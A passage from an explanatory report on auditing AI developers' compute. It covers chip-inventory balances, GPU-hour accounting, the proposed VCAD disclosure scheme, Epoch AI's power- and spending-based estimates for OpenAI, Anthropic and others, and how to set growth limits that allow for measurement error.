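At ten times the scale, the developer would start with 5 million H100e, add 3 million, retire 200,000, and should then have 7.8 million. If the error also grew tenfold, to 50,000, the same gap of 12,000 would be only 0.24 standard deviations, and no auditor would notice it. If the error came from many small independent mistakes, it might grow more slowly, to about 16,000, but that would still be too large for an auditor to notice the gap. A wrong conversion ratio for one type of chip, however, affects every chip of that type, so the resulting error grows in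 proportion to the fleet.

The missing chips are equally useful to the developer in either case. If 12,000 H100s each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days, they would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly nine times the computation used to train Llama 4 Scout, a model Meta released in 2025.

This test comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors call the difference between the recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for". The difference is almost never exactly zero at a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore choose a threshold and investigate only differences above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real losses.

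The table below shows this trade-off for the smaller and the larger AI fleet, assuming that 12,000 H100e really are missing.

| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of an alarm, smaller fleet | Chance of an alarm, larger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 66% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 27% | 0.3% |

In the larger fleet, an alarm is hardly more likely when the chips are missing than when they aren't. For a 95% chance of an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 16,500 H100e in the smaller fleet and 165,000 in the larger one.

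Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at big plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and the error is 1%, one standard deviation is 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of about 260 kg or more from the annual balance alone. They therefore also use cameras and seals, and draw up balances more than once a year.

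If auditors checked five developers every quarter with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would wrongly flag one about once a year. A false alarm might stop work at a site for a recount, or lead a rival government to conclude that the developer cheated. The auditor should agree on the threshold for flagging a developer in advance, because a developer will be tempted to argue for a higher one after seeing the gap.

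An auditor who checks frequently also needs to check the annual total. Suppose a developer removes 4,000 H100e from the count each quarter, each count has an error of 3,000, and each quarter's additions and removals together have an error of 2,000. Each quarterly gap is only about 0.9 standard deviations. Over the year, the gap grows to 16,000, but the error is only about 5,800 because the errors in the counts between the first and the last cancel out. The annual gap is therefore 2.7 standard deviations, which the auditor would probably catch.

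### From chips held to chips used

A complete list of chips doesn't show what the developer did with them. For that, the auditor needs a second balance, in GPU-hours:

available GPU-hours = logged work + idle time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e for two weeks and powers on another 10,000 halfway through. The first group has 100,000 × 336 = 33.6 million GPU-hours available, and the second has 10,000 × 168 = 1.68 million, for a total of 35.28 million. If the logs show 31.6 million hours of work and separate measurements show 2.5 million idle hours, 1.18 million hours are unexplained, equivalent to about 3,500 H100e working for the full two weeks.

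The power-on date matters here too, because if the extra 10,000 H100e had in fact been running from the first day, the developer could have used another 1.68 million GPU-hours and the accounts would still balance.

The balance is also useless if the developer calculates idle time by subtracting logged work from available hours. The two sides are then always equal, because any work missing from the logs counts as idle time. The auditor needs separate evidence that the chips were idle, such as power readings.

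Baker and colleagues describe a stronger version of this check. Secure computers would rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it produces the claimed results, and power meters or other sensors in the data centre would provide an estimate of the total work the chips did. The declared work would then have to add up to that estimate. Engineers could fit such sensors to existing chips, but several technical problems remain unsolved. One is predicting how efficiently a given job could run and how much power it would draw. Without such predictions, a developer could claim that a job ran more slowly than it did and use the spare time for something else.

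### A regular report on how developers use compute

The most detailed plan for such accounts is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026. It has four steps.

Each company would first log all its work in one database. The log would include each job's GPU-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also include the code, the datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that the job started. For work that runs a model, it would also include the model, the number of tokens, and the text itself, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep the text.

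The company would then convert the GPU-hours to a common unit, estimate idle time, and sort the jobs by purpose, using both AI and people. The main question is whether a job counts as "capabilities" work, which for Dean and Larsen includes any job that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Training, experiments on algorithms, data preparation, and running models internally to support any of these all count.

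Their invented example shows a company's compute before and after it moves resources away from capabilities research:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
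| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66% of the compute before the change and 20% after it, because customer conversations that feed into training count towards it too.

The company would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category belonged to capabilities projects, there would be a 96% chance that the sample included at least one of them. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

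Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated legal requirement. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves to make sure they weren't lying.

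Finally, an outside auditor checks the claimed split. Lifland points out that the auditor also has to look for hidden use, which the logs can't show.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They estimate, but haven't tested, that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They published the plan quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail."

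A 6% error could matter a lot under a strict limit. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. If the error means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. A 21% share would still be easy to distinguish from the 66% in their example, so the method seems better suited to verifying large changes than small ones.

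### Can an auditor tell what counts as capabilities research?

The most serious objection to VCAD is that the line between capabilities research and other research is unclear. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases and say they can't give a crisp definition. They think the exact definition matters little, provided that companies can't use compute assigned to other research to make large capability gains. But an auditor would have to judge a project's likely gains before knowing how it turns out.

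Casper and colleagues met the same problem with their exemption for work that only reduces risks. They note that safety and capability work can't be cleanly divided and that developers sometimes present capability work as safety work, which is one reason they want itemised reports. Basic research is also difficult, because developers may not yet know which model will use it.

A developer could exploit this uncertainty without lying. If a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better programmer, the team could describe the project mainly in terms of the first effect. Dean and Larsen count misclassification among the most worrying attacks, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. Their rule that mixed projects count as capabilities work removes some of the ambiguity, but it could also discourage useful safety research when a cap is in force.

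One alternative is to restrict which models a developer may use for research. A deployment lag, for example, would limit AI research to models that are at least a certain number of months old. The researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block the internal use of new models. In a response to him, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as similarly good or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. They would ideally combine the two.

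A deployment lag would make some work easier to classify, because the auditor could check which model did it instead of judging what it was for. But the auditor would still need compute accounts, as Lifland argues, partly to distinguish internal from external work.

### Checking one training run in two ways

For a single training run, the auditor can calculate the total computation from two different sets of records. One method uses the chips:

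FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves. The other method uses the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to improve it. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

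Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025), the technical summary that it published with the models, gives enough information to use both methods.

| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion |
| FLOP from parameters and tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reported H100 GPU-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
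| Implied speed per chip, operations a second | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Implied utilisation | 23% | 26% |

The last row uses the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, so the utilisation would be half as high if the runs used those.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for this kind of training. At that utilisation, Scout's 5.0 million GPU-hours give 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate from the model's size and number of training tokens is near the middle of that range, so Meta's numbers are consistent with each other.

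A consistent result only rules out large errors. If Meta had reported 1 million GPU-hours for Scout, each chip would have had to run faster than its 16-bit peak. But if it had reported 7.5 million, the implied utilisation would still be just over 15%. A developer could therefore hide 2.5 million GPU-hours of other work in a run like this by describing the training as inefficient. To narrow the range, the auditor could look at speed measurements from the run or repeat a small part of it.

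Both sets of figures here come from the developer, so the check would be more convincing if the GPU-hours came from a cloud company's bill and the token count from the training logs. The check also covers only the declared run. Meta used Behemoth, a larger model, as a teacher for Maverick, but the GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick don't include Behemoth's training.

### What company accounts add

Training runs for released models account for only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated this share after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending in documents for their Hong Kong share listings in January 2026. It compared each company's total with the estimated cost of training its released models, and with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

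| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion (estimate) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Even at MiniMax, an auditor who checked every released model perfectly would still have to explain more than three-quarters of the research spending.

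The totals are more certain than the shares. To estimate the cost of a training run, Epoch AI divides the run's FLOP by the speed it expects the chips to achieve, which gives GPU-hours, and multiplies those by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, its assumptions about utilisation and price give a cost of about $1.2 million to $5.6 million. It also gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

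A single model with an uncertain cost estimate can also change the result. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%. To allow for the delay between training and release, Epoch AI matches each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

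An auditor with access to the logs can use the spending total more simply, by checking the logs against it. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, MiniMax's $141 million would buy between 47 and 94 million GPU-hours. If its logs showed only 20 million GPU-hours of research, the implied price would be about $7 an hour, and the auditor could ask whether some work was missing from the logs. The comparison depends on the price, so the auditor should use the prices in the company's contracts where possible.

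Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, gives investors a similar view of a much larger developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. About $2.4 billion of the 2026 figure went to serving customers, and an estimated $5.9 billion or more went to training, research and internal use.

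Research and internal use made up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending. That matches the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example, but Anthropic's figure includes safety research, doesn't separate out idle chips, and is in dollars rather than GPU-hours. The company treats its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Its spending grew 3.8-fold in a year, but without prices, we can't tell how much the number of chips grew. Anthropic's filing gives neither the mix of chips nor the power capacity in gigawatts.

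The figures for future commitments need even more care. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in October. An amendment on 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion and estimated another $150–175 billion in possible payments outside that total. Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

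Other published totals are much lower. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the original filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites estimates of $807 billion from MarketWatch and at least $518 billion from Reuters, and explains that they cover different arrangements and aren't interchangeable. An auditor who compared one kind of figure from October with another kind from November could report large growth even if no new chips had arrived.

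EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, which may be the most useful number for a roll-forward. At its second-quarter rate of $5.6 billion, Anthropic would spend about $22 billion on compute in a year. The larger figure suggests that a lot of new capacity is coming, although some of the money may pay for equipment that will last several years, and not all of it is for computing. An auditor could use the figure to decide where to look for deliveries, but would need the delivery records to determine how many chips Anthropic had gained.

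## How is compute estimated when the records are closed?

When a developer won't share its chip lists and delivery records, outsiders estimate its compute from indirect evidence, usually electrical power or spending. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's model of five developers, released in September 2026. OpenAI is the best case to work through because, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity in terms of power over several years.

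### From megawatts to chips

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She argues that OpenAI's revenue follows its compute. The figures are the company's own declaration, and it wanted to show fast growth. Epoch AI treats them as year-end capacity, so its estimate for the end of 2025 starts from 1.9 GW and then allows for several uncertainties.

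The largest uncertainty is whether the 1,900 MW refers to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Friar doesn't specify which in the post. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance. In the other 10% of cases, it divides the figure by 1.1 to 1.7, the likely ratio of facility power to IT power, which gives between 1,118 and 1,727 MW of IT power.

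Epoch AI favours the IT power reading because technology companies usually quote IT power, and because the other reading would give OpenAI a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weaker, because it uses an expected total to judge the evidence for that total. A developer could settle the matter by defining its figure. SpaceX, for example, reports "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, explains as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw.

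OpenAI also seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 MW. Epoch measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that they were no more precise than the labels. An error of 50 MW is less than 3% of the 2025 figure, but 8% of the 2024 figure and 25% of the 2023 figure.

The company's own total may also be wrong. The chart, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), marks the 2025 bar as an estimate. Epoch multiplies the total by a factor that probably lies between 0.9 and 1.2. After all three adjustments, Epoch's median estimate of OpenAI's IT power is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

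Epoch AI then divides that power among chip types. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Those sales figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says come from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press.

The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. In Epoch AI's figures, a server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and other computing equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1,900 MW would have supported 1.3 million H100e if it had all powered H100s,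 or 2.3 million if it had all powered GB200s.

To work out which chips were running at the end of 2025, Epoch AI also has to estimate how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. It assumes a delay of 1.5 to 6 months. If the delay was longer, fewer Blackwell chips were running by December, so the same power supported less compute. The evidence on this delay is thin. CoreWeave once reported about three months between delivery and earning money from the hardware, and later said "within weeks". Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025.

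### How random sampling produces an interval

Epoch AI combines these doubts by repeated random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input, with likelier values coming up more often, and calculates OpenAI's compute from them. It then repeats this many times with new values. Four draws might look like this, with invented values and the chip mix and equipment overhead combined into one column:

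| Rounding error | IT or facility factor | Accuracy factor | IT power | H100e per MW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 MW | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2,006 MW | 880 | 1.76 million |
| −20 MW | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1,372 MW | 900 | 1.24 million |
| +5 MW | 1.02 | 1.12 | 2,176 MW | 950 | 2.07 million |
| −15 MW | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1,792 MW | 820 | 1.47 million |

After 10,000 draws, the computer would sort the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the median, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gets a median of 1.74 million H100e and an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

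Sampling puts OpenAI's IT power at 1,441 to 2,291 MW. Setting the rounding error and both factors all to the low ends of their 90% ranges would give about 1,230 MW, and setting them all to the high ends would give about 2,440 MW. The sampled interval is narrower because independent errors are rarely all low or all high together.

The lower limit of the interval depends heavily on the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. A typical facility case multiplies the power by 0.73, and with the other inputs at their medians this gives 1,900 × 0.73 × 1.04 = 1,442 MW, almost exactly the lower limit. Confirmation from OpenAI that it meant IT power would therefore probably raise the lower limit more than better data on chip sales would.

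The interval also covers only the uncertainties that the modellers included. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI did not use many non-Nvidia chips in 2025, although OpenAI had signed deals for some, and the sampling does not test that assumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of its ranges involve guesswork, and developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so there is little to check the intervals against. An auditor should therefore treat "90%" as the modellers' judgment, not as a measured success rate.

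### A second estimate from spending

Epoch AI has also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A growing company spends faster at the end of the year than at the start, so its total for the year doesn't directly show how much compute it had on 31 December. Epoch AI therefore estimates the annual rate of spending at each year-end and divides it by the price of one GPU for a year, which is the hourly price multiplied by 8,760 hours.

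If OpenAI's spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it was spending about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimates of 506,000 and 1.64 million H100e therefore imply prices of roughly $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour. Spending grew 2.4 times while the price fell by about a quarter, so estimated compute grew about 3.2 times.

| Date | From power | From spending |
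|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5 times | 3.2 times |

The power and spending models give medians only 6% apart for the later stock, but they give different growth rates because the spending estimate for the earlier date is almost a third higher. If a rule allowed developers to grow their compute up to fourfold in a year, OpenAI would have broken it according to the power model but stayed well within it according to the spending model.

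It's hard to tell from the outside whether the spending model or the power model is right. The two would match at the end of 2024 if OpenAI had paid about $3 per H100e-hour instead of $2.30, or had been spending about $7.7 billion a year instead of $10.2 billion. The lower spending rate would be possible if most of OpenAI's growth in 2025 came late in the year. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its power at both dates, whereas the spending model needs more assumptions to turn yearly totals into year-end rates. That seems reasonable, but the intervals for 2024 overlap so much that the spending model can't be ruled out.

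An auditor who mixed the methods would get two more growth rates. Using spending for the first estimate and power for the second gives growth of 3.4 times, and the reverse gives 4.3 times. A developer that could choose its method at each date could therefore report any of four growth rates for the same chips, two on each side of the limit.

### How errors pass into a growth rate

An error of 10% in either stock changes the growth ratio by roughly 10%. When both stocks have errors, the error in the ratio depends on whether they are related. In Epoch's power model, the median is about 1.39 times the lower limit and the upper limit is about 1.26 times the median, at both dates. Growth would look too low if the 2025 estimate were too low and the 2024 estimate too high. For independent errors, the auditor combines the two factors through their logarithms:

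√((ln 1.39)² + (ln 1.26)²) ≈ 0.40

This corresponds to a factor of about 1.5, so the 90% range for growth is about 3.0 to 6.8 (4.5 divided and multiplied by 1.5). Because that range includes 4, it couldn't show whether OpenAI had stayed under a fourfold limit.

But many of the errors are the same at both dates, so they largely cancel in the growth estimate. Suppose OpenAI's figures for both years are facility power, and facility power was 1.3 times IT power each time. The true IT figures are then 462 MW and 1,462 MW instead of 600 MW and 1,900 MW, but power still grew 3.2 times. A mistake in the power needed for equipment around the servers also cancels if it affects both years equally.

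If the two estimates have a fraction c of their error variance in common, the logarithm of the error factor is multiplied by √(1 − c). The table shows the approximate effect on OpenAI's estimated 4.5-fold growth.

| Share of error variance in common | 90% range for growth |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0–6.8 |
| 50% | 3.4–6.0 |
| 80% | 3.8–5.4 |
| 90% | 4.0–5.1 |

An auditor with the model's code can calculate this directly instead of guessing the share. In each random draw, the auditor would pick one value for each assumption that applies to both dates and separate values for inputs that are separate, such as each year's rounding. The auditor would then calculate both stocks and record their ratio. The ends of the 90% interval come from the sorted ratios.

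Rounding alone leaves OpenAI's earlier growth very uncertain. If each figure could be off by 50 MW, its power capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024 and 2.8 to 3.5 in 2025. Nobody can tell from these figures whether that growth sped up or slowed down.

The best approach is to use the same method at both dates and state the assumptions the two estimates share. Those assumptions must hold at both dates. If OpenAI had quoted facility power in 2024 and IT power in 2025, the true growth in power would be about 4.1 times instead of 3.2, assuming the same ratio of 1.3. The Nvidia-only assumption will also become less reliable as OpenAI's deals for AMD, Amazon and Broadcom chips take effect. An auditor who changes it for the closing estimate should also recalculate the opening one.

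### Anthropic: a rival's memo and a reported bill

Epoch AI had weaker evidence for Anthropic, which had not disclosed its power capacity. Its estimate for the end of 2025 relies mainly on a memo OpenAI sent its investors. According to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW and its own at 1.9 GW. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time (Quartz, 2026), so OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity.

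Because of that possible bias, Epoch AI uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic's power. It then estimates how much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The median estimate is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

The Trainium2 share is a rough guess, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. An auditor can use tests like this to decide which evidence to pursue. Here, a reliable figure for Anthropic's total power would help far more than a precise breakdown of its chips.

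Reported spending gives a different picture. The memo puts Anthropic at about 75% of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's motive can't easily explain the gap, because its memo gives the higher of the two shares. Epoch AI offers several other explanations:

- Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that its bill for the year was small compared with its capacity in December.
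- It may pay less for its compute, because much of its fleet consists of cheaper Amazon and Google chips.
- Its chips may do less work per watt than OpenAI's.
- The power figure and the bill may follow different accounting rules.

Later disclosures partly support the first explanation. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal figure, taken from Anthropic's prospectus, of $7.3 billion for compute in 2025. If that covers the same costs as the prospectus's $2.33 billion for the first half, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much. Spending was also higher in the second quarter than in the first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were up 300% on a year earlier, which puts the 2025 quarter at about $1.4 billion.

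Anthropic's spending grew late in 2025, but OpenAI's did too, so Anthropic was still spending much less at the end of the year. Its spending averaged about $10 billion a year in the second half of 2025 and $13 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026, so its rate at the end of December was probably between the two. That is 41–55% of the $24.4 billion rate estimated above for OpenAI. To have 75% of OpenAI's power on that budget, Anthropic would have had to pay roughly 25–45% less per megawatt than OpenAI.

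Cheaper chips could account for a good part of such a discount. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Google's newest TPU costs its owner 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200 of similar speed. Anthropic rents its TPUs, so it presumably doesn't get all of that saving. Differences in computing power per watt explain much less, since Anthropic has about 865 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI about 890, by Epoch's figures. The companies' accounting may also differ, but nobody outside them can check.

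Anthropic's growth is harder still to estimate, because Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024. It estimated Anthropic's compute at that date from spending instead, which gives 209,000 H100e (145,000–298,000). Comparing this with the later power-based estimate gives growth of 5.7 times, but the change of method may account for part of that. If Anthropic was spending $10 billion to $13 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the prices it paid for compute fell by the same proportion as those implied for OpenAI, using spending at both dates gives growth of about 3.8 to 5.1 times. The 5.7 figure shouldn't be used to test whether Anthropic is within a limit.

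### Developers inside larger companies

Epoch AI's launch figures for the end of 2025 show how much the quality of the evidence varies among the five developers.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
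| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 | Company statements about its sites |

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of the company's chips are at two campuses whose chip counts it has made public. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with an estimate that Google owned 4.98 million H100 equivalents. It assumes that 69% were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those (90% interval: 32–67%). Google has said only that around half its AI compute serves its cloud business, part of which runs DeepMind's models for business customers.

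The delay between sale and use matters more for Google than for OpenAI, because it removes almost a third of Google's chips from the total. Applying a single typical delay to every chip can also give the wrong total. Epoch AI gives the example of a fleet where two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go straight into use. Suppose a company had bought 1 million chips in total by the start of a year and 3 million by the end. If every chip waited a year, only 1 million would be running at the end. With the mixed delays, a third of the 3 million and two-thirds of the 1 million would be running, or 1.67 million chips.

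For the end of 2024, Epoch had even less evidence and assumed that DeepMind's share of Google's compute was between 25% and 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". That gives an estimate of 420,000 H100e, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. The median estimate of DeepMind's compute growth in 2025 is 3.8 times, but if the errors at the two dates were independent, the 90% range would run from about 1.8 to 8.6. Shared errors would narrow that range, though DeepMind's share may really have changed during the year. An estimate this uncertain can show that DeepMind is among the largest users of compute, but it can't show whether growth stayed within a limit.

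### What to report with an estimate

An auditor who has to rely on an inferred quantity should report its source, the method, the interval, and what evidence would overturn it. A record for OpenAI at the end of 2025, using Epoch's figures, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute available to OpenAI on 31 December 2025, probably without chips on which Microsoft serves its own customers |
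| Source | OpenAI's statement of about 1.9 GW, which nobody has independently checked |
| Method | IT power divided among Nvidia chips according to estimated sales |
| Result | 1.74 million H100e, 90% interval 1.25–2.19 million |
| Second method | Spending: 1.64 million H100e, 90% interval 1.14–2.41 million |
| Assumptions shared with the opening estimate | OpenAI quoted the same kind of power at both dates; nearly all its chips were Nvidia's; equipment around the servers needed the same extra share of power |
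| What would overturn it | Confirmation that 1.9 GW is facility power; evidence of a large non-Nvidia fleet; cloud companies' records showing a different mix of chips |

The last row is also useful to the developer, because it lists the documents that would correct a wrong estimate. If OpenAI thought the figure was too high, it could release the cloud companies' records instead of just disputing the result.

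The record also needs the version of the estimation model. Epoch AI's launch post gives SpaceXAI a median of 615,000 H100e and an upper limit of 700,000, while its methodology page gives 635,000 and 787,000 for the same date. Tiny differences are normal because each run uses new random samples, but a 12% difference in the upper limit suggests that the assumptions changed. If a later auditor took the opening figure from one page and the closing figure from a model like the one behind the other page, the comparison would include a small, avoidable error.

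Rounding the result makes its uncertainty easier to see. The launch post lists OpenAI's compute as 1,743,000 H100e, although the interval is more than 900,000 wide. "About 1.7 million" would be better in a headline, while the working papers would keep the unrounded figure so that others can repeat the calculation.

### Writing a limit that allows for error

Suppose an agreement limits each developer to fourfold growth in a year, and the auditor's 90% interval for growth runs from the estimate divided by 1.2 to the estimate multiplied by 1.2. The earlier table gives about that interval for OpenAI if 80% of the error variance is common to both dates. The agreement has to specify what happens when the interval includes the limit.

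An auditor could find a breach only when the whole interval is above 4, which requires an estimate above 4.8 and protects developers from false accusations. A stricter rule, meant to protect everyone else from undetected growth, is to find a breach unless the whole interval is below 4, so a developer passes only if the estimate is below about 3.3. Comparing the estimate alone with the limit is stricter than the first rule but more lenient than the second. The table shows how often an auditor would find a breach under each rule, assuming that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

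| The auditor finds a breach if | True growth 3.5 times (allowed) | True growth 5 times (not allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 4 | 0.2% | 64% |
| The estimate is above 4 | 11% | 98% |
| Any of the interval is above 4 | 67% | Nearly 100% |

The lenient rule misses more than a third of developers that grow fivefold, and the strict rule wrongly flags two-thirds of those that grow 3.5-fold. Under the strict rule, developers would have to aim for growth well below 3.3-fold to be reasonably safe from being wrongly flagged, so in practice the limit would be much tighter than the one they agreed to.

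Both rules get worse when the evidence is poorer. If the error factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2, an auditor using the lenient rule catches only 23% of developers that grow fivefold, and one using the strict rule accuses more than 85% of those that grow 3.5-fold. The lenient rule also rewards secrecy, because closed records widen the auditor's interval, so a developer's estimated growth can reach sixfold before the auditor finds a breach.

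A two-stage rule would avoid much of this. If any part of the interval is above 4, the developer has to open its delivery records and let the auditor count chips. The developer is penalized only if it refuses or if the entire new, narrower interval is above 4. Many developers that had kept to the limit would still face an inspection, which costs money and exposes commercial secrets, but that does much less harm than a false finding of a breach. Developers could also avoid most surprise inspections by opening their records in advance.

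The limit should apply to growth since the original baseline as well as to growth in each year. Under the lenient rule, a developer whose estimated compute grew to 4.8 times the previous year's level every year would reach about 111 times the original baseline after three years, when the limit was meant to allow 64 times. If the auditor also compares the third year directly with the original baseline, and the error factor for that comparison is still 1.2, the auditor would find a breach at an estimate of about 77 times the baseline.

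The parties could also reduce the error by limiting something that auditors can measure more directly, such as power. Meter readings could then replace the assumptions about chip types. But OpenAI's power grew 3.2 times in 2025 while its estimated compute grew 4.5 times, because newer chips do more per watt. If chips kept improving at that rate, a developer could stay within a fourfold limit on power while increasing its compute about 5.7 times. The parties could set a lower power limit to compensate, but they would have to forecast how much chips will improve, and a wrong forecast would make the limit too loose or too tight for every developer.

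## How are data holdings and acquisitions established?

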